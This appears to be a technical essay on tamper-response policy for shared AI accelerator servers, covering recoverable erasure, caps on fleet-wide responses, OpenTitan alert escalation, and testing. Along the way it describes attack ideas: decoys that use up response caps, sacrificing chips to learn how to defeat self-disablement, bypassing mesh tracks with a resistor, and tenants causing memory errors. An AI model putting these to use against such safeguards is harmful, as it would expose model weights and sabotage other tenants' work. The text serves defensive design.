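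An extra check before each disruptive response only partly prevents false responses. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter harmless readings, within a fixed limit, to trigger such responses. The paper proves that an extra check cannot increase the rate of false responses on ordinary data. On altered data, the rate can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest change the attacker can make to the probability of any event. If a tenant's program can shift the readings by a distance of 5 percent, a false-response rate of 0.001 percent could rise to about 5 percent.

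A better approach is to limit the damage from the worst attack instead of estimating how often attacks happen. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) does this for intrusion detectors. It sets a limit on the damage any attack may cause, assuming the attacker starts at the worst possible moment, then looks for the thresholds that stay within that limit with the lowest false-alarm costs. An accelerator needs one such limit for theft and another for sabotage. For example, no break-in may expose more than 1 percent of a model's weights, and no customer account may make other tenants lose more than an hour of work. A design that exceeds the second limit needs different triggers or a milder response, even if sabotage has been rare so far.

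### Fleet-wide limits and decoys

One way to limit the damage is to cap how many machines can respond within a certain time. NVIDIA's NVSentinel software already has such a cap for ordinary faults. It cordons a faulty GPU server, so running jobs continue but no new ones start there. According to NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker*, the software stops cordoning if half of a cluster's GPU servers have been cordoned within five minutes, because a wrongly configured health check is then a likely cause. An operator can also set an absolute limit, which is 20 servers for a 300-server cluster in one of NVIDIA's examples.

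After that, NVSentinel keeps recording faults, but it neither cordons more servers nor returns recovered ones to service until a person investigates and resets it. This design is sensible for faults but would leave a gap against attacks, because an intruder could set off 20 decoys and then break into a twenty-first server without triggering an automatic response. The reset could also hide the real target, since one of its two options discards the fault reports that built up in the meantime.

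Decoys usually take fewer resources than real attacks, and they use up operators' attention. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, give the example of an attacker who repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators too busy to notice the temperature change. In simulations, making selected alerts less prominent reduced the risk by at most 20 percent.

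Three changes make a cap safer. When a machine reaches the cap on a severe response, it should fall back to the next milder one instead of doing nothing. Each hall should have its own allowance, so that decoys in one hall cannot use up another's. Guards should also check some low-priority alarms at random. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that if investigators look only at high-value systems, attackers can work openly on the others.

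### Should erasure have a limit too?

A cap on permanent disablement is easy to justify because erasure remains available after the cap is reached. In the $100 million example, a thief who used decoys to reach the cap would gain at most the last $1 million. It seems to follow that recoverable erasure should have no cap.

Leaving erasures uncapped is right for protecting secrets, because a thief who knew the cap would know how many decoys to prepare. But it also lets a saboteur erase machines as often as they can trigger the sensors. The 60-server training job described earlier loses about 2.9 hours, worth $4,700, each time one server is erased. If somebody triggered an erasure every three hours, the job would lose 97 percent of its time, and the losses would reach $3 million, the price of the destroyed rack, in about 80 days. In practice the job would stop sooner, because if each erased server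 waited a day for inspection, eight would be out of service at once, and a cluster with three spares could not replace them all.

Unlimited erasure is acceptable only if nobody, such as a malicious tenant, can trigger it remotely. The operator can also restore keys more slowly without limiting erasure. For example, after a second unexplained erasure, the server could stay out of service until staff find the cause, while its tenants move to other servers. Otherwise staff may get used to approving restorations and approve one for a server that an intruder controls.

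### How OpenTitan escalates in stages

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, shows how hardware can give software a chance to deal with an alarm before doing anything drastic. It is not part of any accelerator described here, but an accelerator's security processor could work the same way. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* explains that the hardware is a substitute for the processor when an attacker has taken the processor over or it has stopped responding. Its process has five steps:

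1. At startup, firmware assigns each type of alert to one of four classes and can lock the settings until the next reset.
2. When an alert arrives, the hardware adds one to the count for its class and interrupts the processor.
3. Software finds out which alert occurred, deals with the cause if it can, and clears the count and the interrupt.
4. If the count passes a threshold, or software does not clear the interrupt in time, the hardware starts to escalate.
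5. Escalation has up to four phases, each with its own length and response. The responses might be an urgent interrupt, reduced privileges, erased secrets and a reset.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives an example in which escalation begins at the sixteenth alert and the phases last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles. On a chip running at 100 megahertz, the fourth response would start 1.1 milliseconds after the first. The timers are 32 bits wide, so at that speed no phase can last longer than 43 seconds. Software has plenty of time to respond within that limit but a guard does not, so a policy that waits for people needs a separate, slower timer.

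Software can stop an escalation by clearing it, unless the firmware has disabled clearing. Deciding whether to allow this is difficult because an attacker who controls the software can clear alerts too. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* describes a lock that makes an escalation impossible to stop once it has begun, and a fast response that takes as little as four clock cycles. On an accelerator, a broken mesh should trigger the fast response, with the escalation locked. Memory errors should have a higher threshold, software should be able to clear them, and the last phase should at most reset one GPU.

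The two kinds of alert also need separate classes. If they shared a count, a tenant could cause 15 memory errors, and a single harmless mesh reading would then trigger erasure. OpenTitan recommends grouping alerts by their risk and by how often they occur falsely. On a shared accelerator, it is equally important to group them by whether a tenant can cause them.

OpenTitan also guards against cut wires. The alert handler sends test signals at random intervals to the circuits that raise alerts and the circuits that respond to them. If a response circuit goes too long without a test signal, it carries out its response. This stops a thief from blocking the response by cutting a wire, but a broken alert handler could also erase a healthy chip.

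### Can an owner sacrifice a few chips to learn how to defeat the rest?

An owner who wants to remove a restriction can open one chip, see what triggers the response, and try something different on the next. An owner with 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each could destroy 100 of them, or 0.1 percent of the fleet, for $3 million. Critics conclude that self-disabling chips are useless against such an owner.

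The objection is strong, but it doesn't account for the chips and time the owner could still lose after finding a method. Suppose the owner needs 10,000 unrestricted chips. If the method works half the time and each failure disables a chip, the owner loses another 10,000 chips, worth $300 million. If practice raises the success rate to 99 percent, the owner loses only about 100, and the main obstacle becomes the time the work takes. If each chip takes a day in a laboratory, 50 laboratories would need 200 days, which gives inspectors time to notice. Petrie and Aarne likewise write that the feasibility of a large physical attack depends on its success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per chip. These obstacles don't apply to a firmware flaw, which the owner could exploit on every chip without triggering a sensor.

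Inspectors may also notice that an owner is sacrificing chips, if false alarms are rare enough. With one false alarm per chip per century, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year by accident. That number would normally vary by 30 or so, so an owner could hide 50 sacrificed chips in it. With one false alarm per chip per 10,000 years, the fleet would lose about ten a year, and 50 more would be obvious. A treaty could require the owner to hand over every disabled chip for examination.

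A thief trying to steal a model from a running server can also buy accelerators and practise on them, but those chips don't hold the model. On the real server, a failed attempt erases the model and alerts the operator, who can move the other copies. If practice gives the thief an 80 percent chance of success, erasure still protects the model one time in five. Varying the sensor layout between servers would make practice less useful. Sacrificing chips therefore weakens erasure, but it weakens disablement more, because an owner trying to defeat disablement can keep trying.

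### A policy for a shared eight-accelerator server

The server from the opening example, which a hospital, a software company and a student share, can now have a complete policy. The operator is not under suspicion. No such server is on sale, so the example combines existing parts, such as the H100's reset and NVSentinel's cordon, with proposed ones. The server's casing contains a mesh and a radio sensor, and its security controller has enough stored energy to overwrite the HBM. An outside key server, whose rules only a quorum of staff can change, holds the second piece of each storage key.

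| Signal | Automatic response | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Small sensor deviation, or a fault in one GPU | Cordon the server | Automatically, once the checks pass |
| Temperature above the limit | Pause the hot GPUs and keep their data | Automatically, after cooling |
| Memory error or other fault in one tenant's session | End that session and reset its GPU | The tenant restarts on another GPU |
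| Radio sensor unreadable for ten minutes, mesh intact | Save checkpoints for up to one minute, then erase the whole server recoverably | After staff inspect the casing |
| Host or firmware fails its security check | Erase the whole server recoverably | After staff reinstall and check the software |
| Mesh broken or silent, lid opened, or temperature below 0 °C | Erase the whole server recoverably at once | After staff inspect the casing |
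| All outside power lost | Erase the whole server recoverably at once | Automatically, if the sensors and firmware pass their checks |

Erasing after a power cut does little further harm to tenants, because the cut has already ended their jobs. In every whole-server erasure, the controller records the cause, destroys the keys, overwrites the HBM, signals the CPU to destroy its memory key and sends a signed receipt. No administrator can cancel this process.

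Four rules cover people:

- One administrator can cordon or pause a server. A pause ends after 30 minutes unless a second administrator confirms it, and the same account cannot pause that server again that day.
- A remote erasure needs two administrators and a 15-minute delay. A separate signing service allows at most ten an hour across the fleet.
- To open the casing for repairs, staff first move the tenants elsewhere and erase the server. Only then does the controller switch off the lid alarm, so an insider who abuses maintenance finds nothing to steal.
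- Nobody can permanently disable a GPU remotely. Staff may scrap one after finding signs of tampering.

Erasing everything after a single break in the mesh is justified, but only narrowly. Suppose a mistaken erasure costs the operator and the three tenants $5,000 in total, and the software company's model is worth $100 million. The threshold is then 0.005 percent, half the 0.01 percent probability from the earlier example. If the most valuable model on the server were worth only $1 million, the threshold would be 0.5 percent, and the server should wait for a second sensor. An operator could therefore group tenants by the value of their secrets, so that a student isn't affected by false alarms triggered to protect a neighbour's much more valuable model.

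If the operator were a suspect, an inspector would need a say in releasing keys and approving maintenance. The policy would also need a way to disable the GPUs, preferably licences that expire.

### Four incidents

In the first incident, a cooling pump fails, and the heat disturbs the mesh and radio readings. The server pauses the hot GPUs but keeps their data, because none of the mesh's tracks has broken. If the pump is working again within ten minutes, the tenants lose only that time. If the radio sensor stays unreadable for longer, the server saves what it can and erases itself, since an intruder may have stopped the pump to hide a break-in. The hospital then resumes from its checkpoint elsewhere. A drill that cut a track during those ten minutes would still trigger immediate erasure. The policy's weakest point is that a patient intruder might succeed in that time by bypassing a track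 with a matching resistor.

In the second case, the student's account belongs to a saboteur, who runs a program that causes uncorrectable memory errors. The server ends that session and resets that GPU, while the hospital and the software company keep working. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a similar recovery for ordinary faults, in which a server returns to service automatically once the reset succeeds and its health checks pass. The operator bars the account from that GPU and suspends the account if the errors recur when it uses another. The saboteur can still force a whole-server erasure by taking over the host, but a takeover does put the neighbours' secrets at risk. The server also limits how fast each GPU's load can rise, to keep the saboteur from tripping the shared power supply.

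In the third, a thief steals an administrator's password and tries to erase 5,000 servers. The signing service rejects the request because no second administrator has approved it. The thief can still pause every server for 30 minutes, which is a serious outage but destroys no data. If the thief has two administrators' accounts and nobody reacts to the warnings, the servers erase themselves at ten an hour, or about 80 in an eight-hour night, which is fewer than the number of devices the attackers at Stryker wiped every minute. The key server can restore all the erased servers, and no hardware is lost.

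In the fourth case, somebody opens the chassis without permission. The response is the same whether that person is a burglar or a technician who picked the wrong server. If a guard finds a technician, staff inspect the casing, the key server releases the keys, and the hospital and the software company resume within a day. The student, who saved no checkpoint, loses up to two days of work and should get a refund. If it was a burglar, the operator replaces every key the server held and takes the hardware away for examination. The burglar could not have prevented the erasure by opening ten other servers first, because automatic erasure has no fleet-wide limit.

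### Testing the policy without destroying hardware

The operator can first run the rules without letting them act. NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine* describes a dry-run mode in which NVSentinel logs the servers it would have cordoned. A few months of this on real workloads would show which rules are too sensitive. But NVSentinel does not evaluate its fleet-wide limit in a dry run, so the operator has to test that limit separately on a small cluster.

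The next step is to test the wiring. OpenTitan's alert handler can check each connection with test signals that don't trigger a response. A test on a response line lasts one clock cycle and a real order lasts at least two, so the circuits can distinguish them. Writing to OpenTitan's interrupt test register does not add to the alert count, but it starts the timeout if one is set, so a tester who forgets to clear the interrupt could start a real escalation. The documentation is also inconsistent about which threshold makes the first alert escalate. *Theory of Operation* gives 0 and the *Programmer's Guide* gives 1, and an engineer should confirm which is right before putting real keys on the chip.

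To test erasure, engineers can fill a spare server's HBM with a known pattern, load dummy keys, and trigger each sensor in turn. They should cut the power at different moments during the overwrite and then search the memory for traces of the pattern. If a design includes fuses or capacitors for disabling the chip, they can replace the chip with a resistor and measure whether the pulse is strong enough and arrives in time. This tests everything except the damage itself, which the manufacturer can test on chips that have already failed.

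Drills on working servers should follow. Once a month, the operator could move the tenants off one server, open its lid, and time each step from the alarm to the first resumed job. A larger drill would erase 100 empty servers at once to see whether the key server and the staff can keep up.

Finally, the operator should hire people to attack the policy. One team would rent a GPU and spend several weeks trying to make its neighbours lose work. Another would set off 20 decoys and then open one more server. That server passes only if it erases itself as quickly as the first.
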